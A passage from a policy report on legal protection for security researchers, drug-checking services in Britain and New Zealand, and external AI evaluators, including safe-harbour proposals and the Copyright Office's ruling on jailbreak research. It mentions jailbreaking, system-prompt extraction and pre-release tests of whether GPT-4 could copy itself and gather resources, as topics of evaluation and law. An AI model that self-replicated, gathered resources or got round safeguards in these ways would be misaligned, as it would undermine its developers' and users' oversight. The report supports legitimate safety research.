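There is little evidence that these measures changed anyone's behaviour. The American policy may have prevented few federal prosecutions, since the Justice Department said when announcing it that the department had "never been interested" in charging good-faith research. Morrison Foerster's *Justice Department Revises Cyber Crime Charging Policy to Shield Good-Faith Security Research* likewise says the policy made a longstanding informal position official. The policy may mainly benefit researchers who would otherwise have abandoned a project for fear of prosecution, and they do not appear in court records.

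A rise in Belgian reports since 2023 would not show that the new law had an effect either, because it could have happened without the law. Petersen and colleagues note that people registered almost 50,000 software flaws worldwide in 2025, and that the number in the first quarter of 2026 was 25 per cent higher than a year earlier. AI tools have made flaws easier to find. A fair test would compare Belgium with similar countries that kept their old rules, but there seems to be no such study.

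Germany offers some evidence of what happens when researchers lack legal protection. Petersen and colleagues say that volunteers who fear prosecution often report flaws through the national cybersecurity agency or the Chaos Computer Club instead of directly to the company, which leaves these intermediaries with more reports than they can easily handle. After the complaint against Wittmann, the club announced it would no longer tell the Christian Democratic Union about flaws in the party's systems.

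### Reporting to the state in China and licensing in Singapore

Formal rules can also restrict researchers. China's rules on software flaws took effect in September 2021. A company that learns of a flaw in its product must report it to the industry ministry within 48 hours. Researchers may not publish details before a repair is available unless they have arranged it with the company and the ministry. They also may not share details of an undisclosed flaw with any foreign organisation or person except the product's maker.

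The Belgian and Chinese rules both involve a state agency and limit publication, but they serve different purposes. A Belgian researcher reports to the CCB to gain protection from prosecution. The Chinese rules impose duties and give researchers no comparable defence. They also give the government knowledge of new flaws that it could use for espionage before the makers have repaired them.

In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese technology company, privately told the Apache Software Foundation, an American non-profit, about a severe flaw in Log4j, a program used across the internet. Telling the maker first was normal practice outside China, but the Chinese ministry suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well.

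Since 2022, Singapore has required firms and freelancers to hold a licence to sell penetration tests. The government wanted to protect clients, who give testers access to sensitive systems and often cannot judge the quality of their work. Selling tests without a licence can lead to a fine of up to S$50,000, up to two years in prison, or both. The licence covers only the sale of tests, so a licensed tester still needs the owner's consent to enter a computer.

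## Britain and New Zealand replace tolerance of drug checking with licences, 2018 to 2026

In the summer of 2018, The Loop was still testing drugs for festivalgoers with the consent of local police and without a licence. The government said that year that this was a local operating decision and that the Home Office would not block it. By the end of 2026, licensed services in Bristol, London and Glasgow were giving people their own test results. The festival licences announced since 2024, however, allowed only general warnings.

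British officials call these two kinds of service front-of-house and back-of-house testing. In front-of-house testing, people hand in a sample and learn what it contained. In back-of-house testing, chemists examine drugs that guards have confiscated or visitors have put in amnesty bins, and the public hears only about dangerous batches.

### The first licence and a summer without public testing

The Home Office granted the first British licence for drug checking to a drug treatment charity, Addaction (2019). The charity opened the service on 22 February 2019 in Weston-super-Mare, a town in south-west England, with the University of Hertfordshire and The Loop as partners (McCulloch, *Addaction Announces First Ever Home Office Licensed Drug Checking Facility*). Visitors could stay anonymous. Staff tested each sample in about ten minutes while its owner filled in a short questionnaire. HuffPost's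 *UK's First Licensed Drug-Checking Service Is Now Open* (2019) reported that the pilot would end on 15 March, although the licence lasted a year.

That summer The Loop could not offer front-of-house testing at any British festival. At Boomtown, where it had tested more than 1,100 samples in 2017, the organisers learned only the week before that the service was in doubt, and they blamed "ongoing legal complexities". The Loop said nobody had forbidden the testing and the organisations involved had run out of time, according to TheFestivals' *Boomtown’s drugs testing service has been cancelled at the last minute* (2019). Another provider, TICTAC, still tested drugs from the amnesty bins and security staff.

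The first licence may have made unlicensed testing harder to defend by showing that a lawful route existed. But neither Boomtown nor The Loop gave that as the reason. The licence was also for a building in a town, so it was of little use to a charity working from a tent.

### Police in a "no-man's land"

Fiona Measham, The Loop's founder, told a UK parliamentary committee in March 2021 that the Home Office had only ever licensed permanent laboratories, and that the address on a festival licence would be a field. Each licence cost several thousand pounds, and The Loop might need one for every festival. The licence was also for handling controlled drugs, which she said was a little different from a licence for drug checking.

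Justin Bibby, a senior Staffordshire officer, had approved testing at the Kendal Calling festival. The organisers made the request to the local safety advisory group, which brings together the council, police and other services. Bibby then consulted the Crown Prosecution Service and the director of public health. The tolerance zone needed no extra officers, only a good briefing for those on duty. But Bibby said larger-scale testing would need a change in the law.

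Other forces decided differently. The Metropolitan Police had refused several requests for testing from We Are FSTVL, a festival in Essex. Jason Harwin, who spoke for police chiefs on drugs, said the decision depended on how willing each chief was to go against the law. He said that officers were stuck in "a no-man's land" and that public health bodies should make the decision.

In May 2021, the UK Parliament committee report *The future of UK music festivals* recommended that the Home Secretary use an existing power under the Misuse of Drugs Act to make drug checking lawful before that summer's festivals. It recommended that the government then create a dedicated licence with minimum standards.

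The government accepted neither step. It would not support front-of-house testing without further study of the possible unintended consequences, which the medical provider for the Glastonbury and Reading festivals had raised as a concern. In DCMS's *Government response to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Select Committee report* (2021), it promised to "continue to support back-of-house testing". The next sentence said that anyone who wanted to possess controlled drugs lawfully, including for testing, could apply for a licence. An organiser could later reasonably conclude from the response that the government was content with existing practice, while a Home Office lawyer could point to the reminder about licences.

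### Two days before Parklife

The charity The Loop tested drugs behind the scenes at every Parklife festival in Manchester from 2014 to 2022, under a memorandum of understanding with the police, the council and the festival's organiser. In June 2023 it asked the Home Office to clarify its policy. On 8 June, 48 hours before the festival, the Home Office replied that The Loop needed a controlled drugs licence. The testing did not go ahead, and the charity's staff could only offer advice.

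The Home Office said that nothing had changed. In one statement it dated the requirement to regulations of 2001, and in another it said its position had been the same for 50 years. It added that it was only the regulator and that the police were responsible for enforcing the law. *Why are the Tories cracking down on festival drug testing?* (Glover, 2023) reported that festivals had been able to get around the requirement by obtaining police consent.

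Sacha Lord, Parklife's co-founder, called it "frankly laughable" to deny that this was a reversal. He argued that the ministry had known about festival testing since 2014. The Night Time Industries Association, a trade body, said testing had taken place under memoranda for ten years. The ministry had lent The Loop a machine for its first event.

The Home Office was right that the law had long required a licence to possess controlled drugs unless an exemption applied, but the organisers were right about how festivals had operated in practice. The Loop (2024) described the licences it received the following year as the first ever issued for testing at a British festival. If so, the ministry had allowed festival testing without a licence for nearly a decade, and had never granted a licence for it. The ministry was entitled to start enforcing the rule, but presenting this as no change was misleading.

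### The fee, the wait and the fixed address

Organisers complained about three features of the licence. The table compares their complaints with the ministry's published terms, which are more recent and may differ slightly from the 2023 terms.

| | Reported in June 2023 | Home Office terms |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | More than £3,000 | £3,133 to possess drugs or £3,655 to supply them; renewal costs £326, or £1,371 with an inspection |
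| Waiting time | About three months | Up to 16 weeks before officials make contact to arrange an inspection |
| Premises | A named, permanent site | An inspection for every first licence and every new site |

The government lists these fees in *Controlled drugs and precursor chemicals*. Applicants usually pay only after a decision, and the ministry refunds fees already paid if it refuses the licence. Measham had told MPs that a full front-of-house service at a large festival, with up to 35 chemists and 35 health workers, would cost £50,000 to £60,000 if everyone were paid. The licence fee is about a twentieth of that. But The Loop relied on volunteers and did not charge festivals, so it had no such budget to cover the fee, and it would have owed more if it needed a licence for each site.

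The wait was a greater obstacle. According to the Home Office's guidance for applicants, *Controlled drugs*, everyone named on the form also needs a criminal-record check from one particular company, and missing information extends the 16 weeks. An organiser who had applied on the day of the ministry's message could have waited until 28 September, after the festival season, just to hear about an inspection.

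The guidance does not say that premises must be permanent, although its references to sites and inspections suit a building much better than a tent. Lord's lawyers argued that the ministry wanted named premises because most licence holders store drugs and need to lock them away. A festival laboratory typically destroys the small amounts it tests. The lawyers considered this a matter of policy, and their view gained support in 2024, when the ministry licensed The Loop's mobile laboratory without any change to the law.

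### Why the memorandum failed

After the cancellation, Greater Manchester Police still described festival testing as an important source of intelligence and a help in keeping people safe, according to DJ Mag's *New licence requirement for festival drug checking facilities “puts people at risk”*. But the Home Office had not signed the memorandum, and although the police could decline to enforce the law, they could not waive the requirement for a Home Office licence.

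In principle they could have gone on doing so. Police and security officers held the confiscated drugs and took them to the laboratory themselves, according to a *Guardian* report archived by News Sniffer. But the responsible ministry had now said that unlicensed tests would not comply with the law, so neither the police nor the charity they were helping could claim that the position was unclear. The Loop also had reason to be cautious because its planned service in Bristol depended on a licence from the same ministry.

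The charity had asked whether it was complying with the law, as a careful lawyer would advise. Asking can be risky under a tolerance arrangement, which may last only while officials do not have to answer that question. Many of the summer's biggest festivals ran their usual testing anyway, according to Lenthall (2023), in *Sacha Lord & NTIA Reject Home Office Denial of Drug Testing U-turn*. Complete Music Update's *Government confirms it has issued drug-testing licences to “some of the leading* (2024) instead described testing that year as drastically reduced. Neither gives a count, and both could be right if large festivals continued under their own arrangements while others stopped testing.

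The arrangement did not require the Home Office to give notice, and testers had no interim permission while they applied for a licence. The ministry could have announced the licence requirement in the autumn and let existing services continue for one more season. Its timing instead left Parklife without any testing that summer, which was a worse result by the ministry's own standards, since it supported testing confiscated drugs.

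Lord and the Night Time Industries Association threatened to seek judicial review. Local Government Lawyer's *Home Office facing judicial review challenge over decision to require controlled drugs* reports their arguments that the decision broke a legitimate expectation, that its timing was unfair, that the Home Office had consulted nobody, and that insisting on fixed premises was irrational given the risk to life. They asked the Home Office to agree to a new memorandum, or to consult properly and allow time to comply.

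The complaint about timing seems the most persuasive, because the ministry could easily have avoided the harm. The claim of legitimate expectation was weaker, because the memoranda were promises by the police and councils, and the government's 2021 statement of support came with a reminder about licences. The ministry replied in July that venues should apply and that it had received no applications for major festivals that summer. Lord answered that this was unsurprising because an organiser who applied would have to shut down its existing testing.

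Thirty-one MPs, including three from the governing Conservative Party, added to the pressure by signing a letter about the decision. In August the Home Affairs Committee noted that back-of-house testing had run for years under local memoranda and called for testing at the following summer's festivals, according to Rolling Stone UK's *Allow drug testing at festivals next summer new report tells Home Office*.

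The same month, a coroner who had investigated a death at Leeds Festival asked the government to clarify its position. In *Inquest into the Death of David Joesph Celino*, the policing minister, Philp (2023), encouraged testers to apply early for the next season. He said he expected any festival service to be back-of-house, because most of its users would be recreational and individual results might suggest that taking a drug could be safe.

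### Licences from 2024

The licences arrived in time for the next Parklife. In May 2024 The Loop announced it would test at two festivals. The Home Office's *Licensed drug testing continues at music festivals this summer* called the licences a continuation of long-standing policy and said more would follow within weeks. The chemists could test drugs from amnesty bins, guards and paramedics and warn everyone at the festival, but could not tell individuals what their own samples contained.

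In November 2024 the charity obtained a licence for year-round back-of-house testing at two nightclub venues, Drumsheds in London and The Warehouse Project in Manchester. The venues pay for it, according to Complete Music Update's *Major breakthrough for drugs safety as The Loop announces year round drug* (2024). The ministry was now licensing mobile laboratories in places where people took drugs, which had seemed out of reach three years earlier.

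Front-of-house services developed separately and more slowly. In May 2022 the University of Liverpool's *UK's first Home Office licensed regular drug-checking service to open* (2022) announced that The Loop had a licence for Bristol and would open there on 28 May, then run monthly with city council funding. Measham dates the start of the regular service to 27 January 2024, 20 months after the announced opening. She called the Bristol licence a "test case" that several other services had been waiting for before they applied, so the delay in Bristol also held them up.

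The Loop opened London's first service in March 2026 with support from the Metropolitan Police, which had repeatedly refused We Are FSTVL. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *London's first drug-checking service could expand to more cities* (2026) reports that the service runs on the first Saturday of the month in Camden and the third in Hackney. London, with about nine million people, therefore has two testing days a month, and someone who buys a suspicious pill may have to wait a fortnight. leafie's *The Loop to launch free drug-checking service in Birmingham* describes plans for two more sites, which Birmingham's council will fund.

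Scotland took longer, although its government wanted the services and was paying for them. The Home Office in London still controls drug licensing. Scottish plans to apply stalled in early 2022 and resumed only after the UK government clarified its criteria, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Scottish government to seek licences for street drug-checking facilities*. Aberdeen and Dundee applied first, and Glasgow followed in 2024. Glasgow received approval in October 2025, while Aberdeen and Dundee were still waiting and Edinburgh was preparing to apply.

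The Glasgow service then postponed its opening from 5 October 2026 because of "operational and technical complexities" (Bone, 2026, *Scotland’s first drug-checking service opens in Glasgow with more sites to follow*). It opened on 9 November. It serves adults who are dependent on illegal drugs, and their samples also go to a national laboratory at the University of Dundee (Scottish Government, 2026, *Scotland’s first drug-checking service opens*). The government has put more than £1.5 million into the pilot. Services in Aberdeen and Dundee are due to open within months.

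| Service | Licence announced | Opened | Who receives results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weston-super-Mare | February 2019 | February 2019 | The person who brought the sample |
| Bristol | May 2022 | January 2024 (regular service) | The person who brought the sample |
| Parklife and one other festival | May 2024 | Summer 2024 | Festival services, with public alerts |
| Drumsheds and The Warehouse Project | November 2024 | Year-round from the 2024 licence | Venue and emergency services, with public alerts |
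| Camden and Hackney | March 2026 | March 2026 | The person who brought the sample |
| Glasgow | October 2025 | November 2026 | The person who brought the sample |

Licensing gave testers a secure legal position, but the festival licences do not allow the consultations that The Loop offered festivalgoers between 2016 and 2018. At those consultations in 2016, many visitors handed over drugs that were not what the seller had claimed. An alert about a blue pill can reach far more people than a consultation, but it does not help someone whose white powder looks like all the others on the site.

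Philp's distinction between festivals and other places is also hard to defend. A clubber in Hackney can learn what is in a pill on Saturday afternoon and take a similar one that night. If an individual result makes drug use seem safe at a festival, it should do so in a city too. A better argument for treating festivals differently is that the benefit of front-of-house testing there was still disputed in 2021, when police witnesses told MPs that the evidence was growing but limited. But refusing to license such services makes that evidence hard to collect.

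### New Zealand legislates first

In New Zealand, too, volunteers from a group called KnowYourStuffNZ tested drugs at festivals for several years without clear legal permission. Organisers were nervous about inviting them because knowingly allowing premises to be used for drug offences was a crime, and an organiser who announced a testing tent came close to admitting knowledge of drug use.

In December 2020, New Zealand's parliament passed the Drug and Substance Checking Legislation Act. It allowed testing services to handle controlled drugs to find out what a substance contained or to dispose of a sample. The Act was to last 12 months while the health ministry designed a permanent system. Parliament made the arrangement permanent in late 2021.

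Drug checking providers in New Zealand now need a licence from the Ministry of Health. The ministry's *Drug Checking Service Provider Licensing Handbook* (2022) says that the ministry issues, renews, suspends and cancels licences, and can impose or change their conditions. The handbook's definition of drug checking, like The Loop's, covers advice as well as chemical testing.

The 2020 Act protected testers more than visitors. UK Parliament noted that members of the public still committed an offence by possessing controlled drugs. Harwin had told the same committee that New Zealand was making it legal to carry drugs to a test, and worried that anyone the police stopped could claim to be on the way to one. The Act avoided that problem by leaving possession illegal, so visitors, as in Britain, still rely on the police not to enforce the law on their way to the service.

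In the first summer under the Act, testers found that about half of the substances sold as MDMA at recent New Zealand festivals were something else, MPs heard in early 2021. The figure gave users and medics good reason for caution, but it probably overstates the problem across the whole market, because people are more likely to have a drug tested if they already doubt it. It also doesn't show whether the Act reduced poisonings, which would require a comparison with earlier summers that accounted for changes in the drug supply and in the number of people using the service.

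### An old drugs law and a purpose-built one

A British licence permits an organisation to possess or supply controlled drugs, whether it is a pharmaceutical company or a charity that checks drugs. Officials designed the process with theft and storage in mind, so it focuses on sites, safes and criminal records. New Zealand licenses drug checking itself, so its health ministry can set conditions on the testing and the advice as well as on security. Its licence both permits a provider to handle drugs and officially recognises that the provider is fit to do the work.

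The temporary Act also let New Zealand's testers work lawfully for a season while officials wrote the detailed rules. Britain had no such transition. The British committee had recommended almost the same sequence, but the culture minister told it that her department had not discussed learning from New Zealand with the Home Office.

Legislation needs a willing majority in parliament, and one British MP predicted hostile headlines for any politician who supported drug checking. Harwin wanted to see evidence from New Zealand before Britain changed its law. The Home Office also showed that, once it was willing to allow lawful testing, it could license festivals within a year under the existing law.

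British testers are in a difficult position because so much depends on the ministry's discretion. The ministry alone decided that a mobile laboratory could qualify after all, that festivalgoers may not have individual results, and that Scottish cities should wait for clearer criteria. New Zealand's ministry can also suspend or cancel a provider's licence. But parliament has established that drug checking is worth licensing, and an official cannot reverse that in a message two days before a festival, although a later government could, as Queensland's did.

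## AI evaluators work by invitation and under terms of service, 2023 to early 2026

While British drug checkers needed a licence from a ministry, external evaluators of AI models have mostly needed permission from the company that made the model, because most of their tests break the company's rules and not the law. Developers of leading models can invite evaluators to test them, often before release, under an agreement that sets out what the evaluators may do. Everyone else has to wait for the release, open an account and accept terms of service that may forbid the test.

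### Testing by invitation

In early 2023 OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center, a Californian non-profit, test GPT-4 before its release. The centre's testing team, which later became the independent organisation METR, examined whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help. The team could not fine-tune the model (train it further) and did not test the final version.

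An invited tester does not break the terms of service by producing dangerous output that the company asked for. But the company decides who tests, what they see and often what they may say. METR said that its August 2025 report on GPT-5 needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff before publication.

OpenAI also runs a network of outside red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, OpenAI selects members through an application process, commissions each piece of work and chooses who does it. Some members take part for as little as five to ten hours a year, which is enough to try a few ideas on a new model but not to run a research programme the company didn't ask for.

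### Agreements with government institutes

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park where leading developers agreed that governments should test new models before release. The United States created its own institute within the federal standards agency. In August 2024 the American institute signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic that provided for access to major new models before and after release. It planned to work with its British counterpart and suggest safety improvements to the companies. Later that year the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

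In 2025 the British institute was renamed the AI Security Institute and the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but the access continued. CyberScoop noted that OpenAI and Anthropic have said government researchers found a range of unknown vulnerabilities and attack techniques in their models. This is the companies' own account, but they had little reason to exaggerate flaws in their products.

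These memoranda had a firmer legal basis than the one that covered drug testing at Parklife, because a developer can waive its own terms of service. The agreements were voluntary, however, so a developer that stopped sharing its models would have broken a promise but no law. They also gave no rights to evaluators outside government.

### What the terms of service forbid

A developer's terms of service bind users to its usage policy, which lists what they may not do with its model, including much that is legal. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney prohibited much of the research, including jailbreaking (writing prompts to get round a model's safeguards), that had exposed flaws in AI models.

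A company can respond to a breach of its terms by closing the researcher's account or suing. For many researchers, losing the account matters more because they use it for other work. Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven developers and found that only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement, and that OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney had an appeals process.

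Some developers already had safe harbours, but mainly for traditional security research, such as finding a way into someone else's account. They usually didn't protect a researcher who got a chatbot to produce hate speech or weapons advice. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which published a summary of the paper, described two partial exceptions. Cohere allowed adversarial attacks on its model if researchers disclosed flaws properly, though it made no explicit legal promise. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research" after seeing a draft of the paper.

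Models with downloadable weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) avoid part of the problem because researchers can run them on their own computers, where the developer has no account to suspend. Longpre and colleagues say this is one reason so much independent testing used Meta's Llama models. But results from Llama may not apply to a more capable model available only through its developer's servers.

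### Bans, warnings and the evidence of deterrence

Longpre and colleagues report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney have each suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. The team withheld most details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders cannot check what the researchers had done or why the companies suspended the accounts.

The best-documented case involves Reid Southen, an artist and one of the paper's co-authors. He showed that Midjourney's image generator could closely reproduce copyrighted work. The company banned him twice after he first reported his results. He opened two more accounts to finish the project, and Midjourney banned those too, without refunding his subscriptions. It also added a warning to its terms that users who tried to violate intellectual property rights might face legal action or a permanent ban.

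Another team comparing jailbreaks across several chatbots left Baidu's Ernie out of its main study, partly because repeated attempts led to account suspension, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024). The team reported no trouble testing OpenAI's, Microsoft's and Google's chatbots.

In September 2024 OpenAI emailed users who had tried to make its o1 model reveal its hidden reasoning and threatened to withdraw their access. Marco Figueroa, who ran bug bounties for generative AI at Mozilla, received one of these emails and complained that it hindered his safety research. OpenAI had earlier accused the New York Times of hacking ChatGPT to gather evidence for the newspaper's copyright lawsuit. Although that accusation arose in a commercial dispute, it showed researchers that a developer might describe unwelcome testing as hacking.

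Refusals are harder to document because access programmes often do not tell applicants they were rejected. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI helped. In a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre added that researchers without such connections feared for their accounts and for their chances of a job at these companies.

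There seems to be no proper survey of how many evaluators these risks have deterred. The paper relies on informal conversations among its authors and their colleagues. The authors acknowledge that this sample leaves out people who never started such research, whom a study of deterrence most needs to include. The evidence shows that companies have banned people for useful work, but not how often this happens or how much research it has prevented. No developer sued an evaluator in any of these cases.

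### When a test may be a crime

An evaluator who types prompts and reads the answers usually breaches a contract at most. The US Justice Department's 2022 policy on good-faith research offers evaluators limited reassurance because it concerns security flaws. Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of the bug-bounty company HackerOne, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". For instance, a test of whether a model gives biased medical advice does not look for a security flaw in the usual sense.

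The risk probably rises after a ban, which may count as revoking the owner's permission. A researcher who then opens a new account is in a weaker position than one who only broke the original terms.

A tester can commit a more serious offence when a test goes beyond conversation with the model or produces output that is itself illegal. The table shows where this can happen under US law.

| Hazard | Usually a breach of contract at most | May be an offence | Who could permit it |
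|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Having a model attack a practice network that the tester owns | Letting it attack someone else's live system | The owner of that system |
| Biological weapons | Asking for laboratory advice about a dangerous pathogen | Growing or holding a listed pathogen to check the advice | The Federal Select Agent Program |
| Nuclear weapons | Asking about physics found in textbooks | Disclosing classified weapons information | The Energy Department, by clearing both the testers and the computer system |
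| Sexual abuse images of children | Testing separately for adult nudity and ordinary pictures of children | Creating or keeping an abuse image | Congress, by changing the law |

A developer's consent covers only the second column, so an AI company cannot authorise an attack on a hospital's network. Evaluators can build a copy of the network instead, although the copy may be easier to attack than the original. In biology, they can ask experts to grade a model's written advice or have novices try similar techniques on a harmless organism. Neither method fully shows whether the advice would work with the dangerous organism.

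Testing AI models for nuclear weapons knowledge is different because the information may be illegal to share. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts data on the design of nuclear weapons, even if a private person worked it out without access to secret documents. Communicating such data is a crime if the person has reason to believe it will be used to harm the United States or help a foreign country. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb that drew on unclassified sources. It dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so the courts never finally decided how far the restriction reaches.

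An evaluator without a security clearance cannot check a model's alarming answer about weapons design against classified information, and publishing it could be an offence if the answer is correct. Since 2024, Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for the US nuclear stockpile and has experts who can make that comparison.

### Sexual abuse images

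Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, reports that US federal law has no general exception for companies or independent researchers who test whether a model can produce sexual abuse images of children. A narrow defence covers someone who possessed fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, but it suits people who come across an image by accident, not researchers who set out to generate them.

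The law is less clear about images that depict no real child. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on computer-generated images that were not legally obscene. But a tester cannot know in advance what a model will produce. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, pointed out in Tech Policy Press' *The Policy Implications of Grok's Mass Digital Undressing Spree* that using a computer to turn a picture of an identifiable child into abuse material has been a federal crime for 30 years. She thinks text-only conversations raise different issues.

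OpenAI said in *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) that testing models with child sexual abuse material was illegal even if the material was simulated. The company also bans users who try to generate abuse images and reports them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. An uninvited evaluator could therefore lose their account and face a police investigation, even if they had good reasons.

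Testers have looked for indirect methods. Thorn, a non-profit that develops child-protection technology, suggests that a model able to depict both children and adult nudity can combine the two. Developers might therefore make a model safer by removing either from its training data. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, tested this idea with a harmless combination. After her team removed about 94 per cent of the training data for a concept such as children, the model could still produce a child wearing glasses. Her preliminary results suggest that checking the training data is a poor substitute for testing the finished model.

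Thorn's engineers do less of this testing than they would like because they are unsure which parts are legally risky. They send their models to partners authorised to handle the material, and waiting for their feedback slows the work.

Arkansas law has an exception for adversarial testing, but the exception does not protect anyone from federal charges. In its *Child Protection Blueprint*, OpenAI asks other states for a good-faith safe harbour, which would have the same limit. Pfefferkorn favours a narrow federal statute. The Justice Department could instead publish a letter promising not to prosecute, but a later administration could withdraw it.

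Opponents fear that abusers would claim to be safety testers, so Pfefferkorn proposes protecting only people who work for a particular company or have a contract with it. This would make false claims much harder, but it would also exclude any evaluator the company had not chosen. The restriction seems justified for this hazard because the output is itself the harm and a company could still hire outside specialists.

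### The safe harbour proposal

For most other tests, Longpre and colleagues wanted protection to depend on how researchers behaved rather than on whether a company had selected them. In a March 2024 proposal with 23 authors, accompanied by an open letter, they asked developers to make two voluntary commitments.

The first is a legal safe harbour, in which a developer would promise not to sue anyone who did good-faith research under its disclosure policy. It would treat the research as authorised under anti-hacking law, make no claim under section 1201 of US copyright law and waive any terms of service that prohibited the work. If someone else sued the researcher, the developer would make it known that the research was in good faith. The developer could not be the sole judge of good faith.

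The second is a technical safe harbour, which would protect researchers' accounts. The developer would make reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith researchers, let them appeal any penalty, and restore their accounts if the appeal succeeded. It also could not restrict research because it went against the company's interests. Without this commitment, a researcher protected from lawsuits could still lose access to the model.

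In return, researchers would test only the systems the policy covered and report flaws promptly. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or longer if publication would break the law. They could not disrupt a service, harm its users or deliberately look at other people's data. If they came across such data, they would have to stop, report it and delete their copies.

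The proposal does not cover crimes, and a company could not have offered protection from prosecution. Longpre and colleagues recommended that governments issue guidance on testing for illegal content and, where appropriate, create safe harbours by statute or prosecution policy.

### People who only claim to be researchers

Someone seeking instructions for a weapon could claim to be testing the model. The paper addresses this objection by basing protection on a review of what the person had done, rather than on their claim to be a researcher. Anyone who broke the law, kept a flaw secret or used it to cause harm would fail that review, and companies could still act against misuse.

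This works well for lawsuits, which always come after the event, but less well for account suspensions. When an account repeatedly asks about nerve agents, the company has to decide immediately whether to block it, and it cannot take back its answers if the user is later found to have acted in bad faith. Longpre and colleagues recognise that this makes the technical safe harbour harder to design, and they offer two ways to run it.

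Under one option, universities, non-profits or a public body would approve researchers in advance. Each organisation would have its own access keys so that the developer could trace requests to it. It would also be responsible for misuse by researchers it approved. Meta had already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data. Under the other option, developers could still suspend accounts, but researchers would have a transparent way to appeal, preferably to independent reviewers.

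Prior approval seems better suited to the most dangerous tests, because it establishes who the researcher is before they see any output. But it brings back some of the drawbacks of a licence. The authors themselves warn that a developer might accept only a few partner organisations and exclude its critics. An appeal is open to more people, but if a researcher wins one after three months, the company may already have replaced the model.

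### The Copyright Office rejects an exemption

Researchers also asked the US government to remove one of the legal risks. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions from section 1201, the ban on bypassing access controls. An existing exemption for security research applies to devices that the researcher has lawfully acquired or systems whose owner has agreed, so it is little help to someone who tests a chatbot on its developer's servers without permission. The petitioners wanted a new exemption for research into the trustworthiness of AI, including bias and harmful output.

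The Register of Copyrights, who heads the U.S. Copyright Office, recommended against it in October 2024. She called the research valuable but concluded that section 1201 probably did not apply to it. The petitioners had identified three technical barriers:

- **Accounts.** A banned researcher who opens a new account is using valid login details. Most district courts have held that this is not circumvention, even if it breaks the terms of service.
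- **Rate limits.** These restrict how many requests a user can send in a given time. A researcher who adds delays between requests is complying with the limit.
- **Safeguards against harmful output.** An almost endless variety of prompts gets past them in ordinary use, so they do not control access to the model. The system also appears to process a jailbreak prompt in the same way as any other prompt.

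In her view, the companies' control of their own servers held researchers back, and an exemption would not change that. She also found no specific example of research abandoned because of section 1201. An exemption might have done harm by implying that similar research outside its terms was illegal.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises on these decisions, agreed with her about accounts and rate limits. But it thought a jailbreak could count as circumvention if it made a model reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer adds to a conversation. It also gave more weight than she did to researchers' statements that the law discouraged them. It supported an exemption.

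The U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024) announced that the Librarian had adopted the Register's recommendation in full. The decision covers three years from 28 October 2024. Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office told IPWatchdog that the decision was not a statement about the policy behind the research (*Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024).

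The petitioners lost, but an evaluator accused of circumvention can now cite the Register's view that jailbreak prompts are unlikely to break this law. A court could still disagree, and the decision does not protect evaluators from bans or claims for breach of contract. The Register said she would in any case have significant reservations about exempting tests on other people's servers, partly because running a large model costs its owner money.

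### HackerOne's framework

That left evaluators relying on the companies' own promises. In February 2025, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for third-party evaluation. The following month a larger group, again led by Longpre, published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which repeated the call for legal safe harbours and proposed a standard form for reporting flaws. It also called for a way to pass each report to everyone affected, since a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others.

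On 20 January 2026 HackerOne launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard text that its customers can adopt. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised and take no legal action over it. According to HackerOne (2026), the company also grants limited exemptions from its terms of service and supports researchers if someone else brings a claim against them.

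HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, a guide for customers and researchers, addresses one of the main complaints about earlier policies. It says that a company should not decide alone whether someone acted in good faith and may not withdraw protection retroactively. If the two sides cannot agree, they should look to established best practice. But HackerOne does not mention an independent body to settle the dispute, and its published list of commitments does not include keeping a researcher's account open. HackerOne therefore provides most of the legal safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed but little of the technical one.

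The protection covers only AI systems that the company owns or controls. A bank that builds a customer-service chatbot on another firm's model can invite people to test the chatbot, but it cannot stop the model's developer from objecting. Adopting the protection also does not add to the systems that a company already allows people to test. New HackerOne customers get its older safe harbour for security research by default, but they have to opt in to the AI version.

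HackerOne's launch announcement listed Anthropic, General Motors, Goldman Sachs and the US Defense Department as HackerOne customers, but did not identify any company that had adopted the framework. Companies that adopt the safe harbour can display a badge on their HackerOne page, so researchers can check for it before starting a test.

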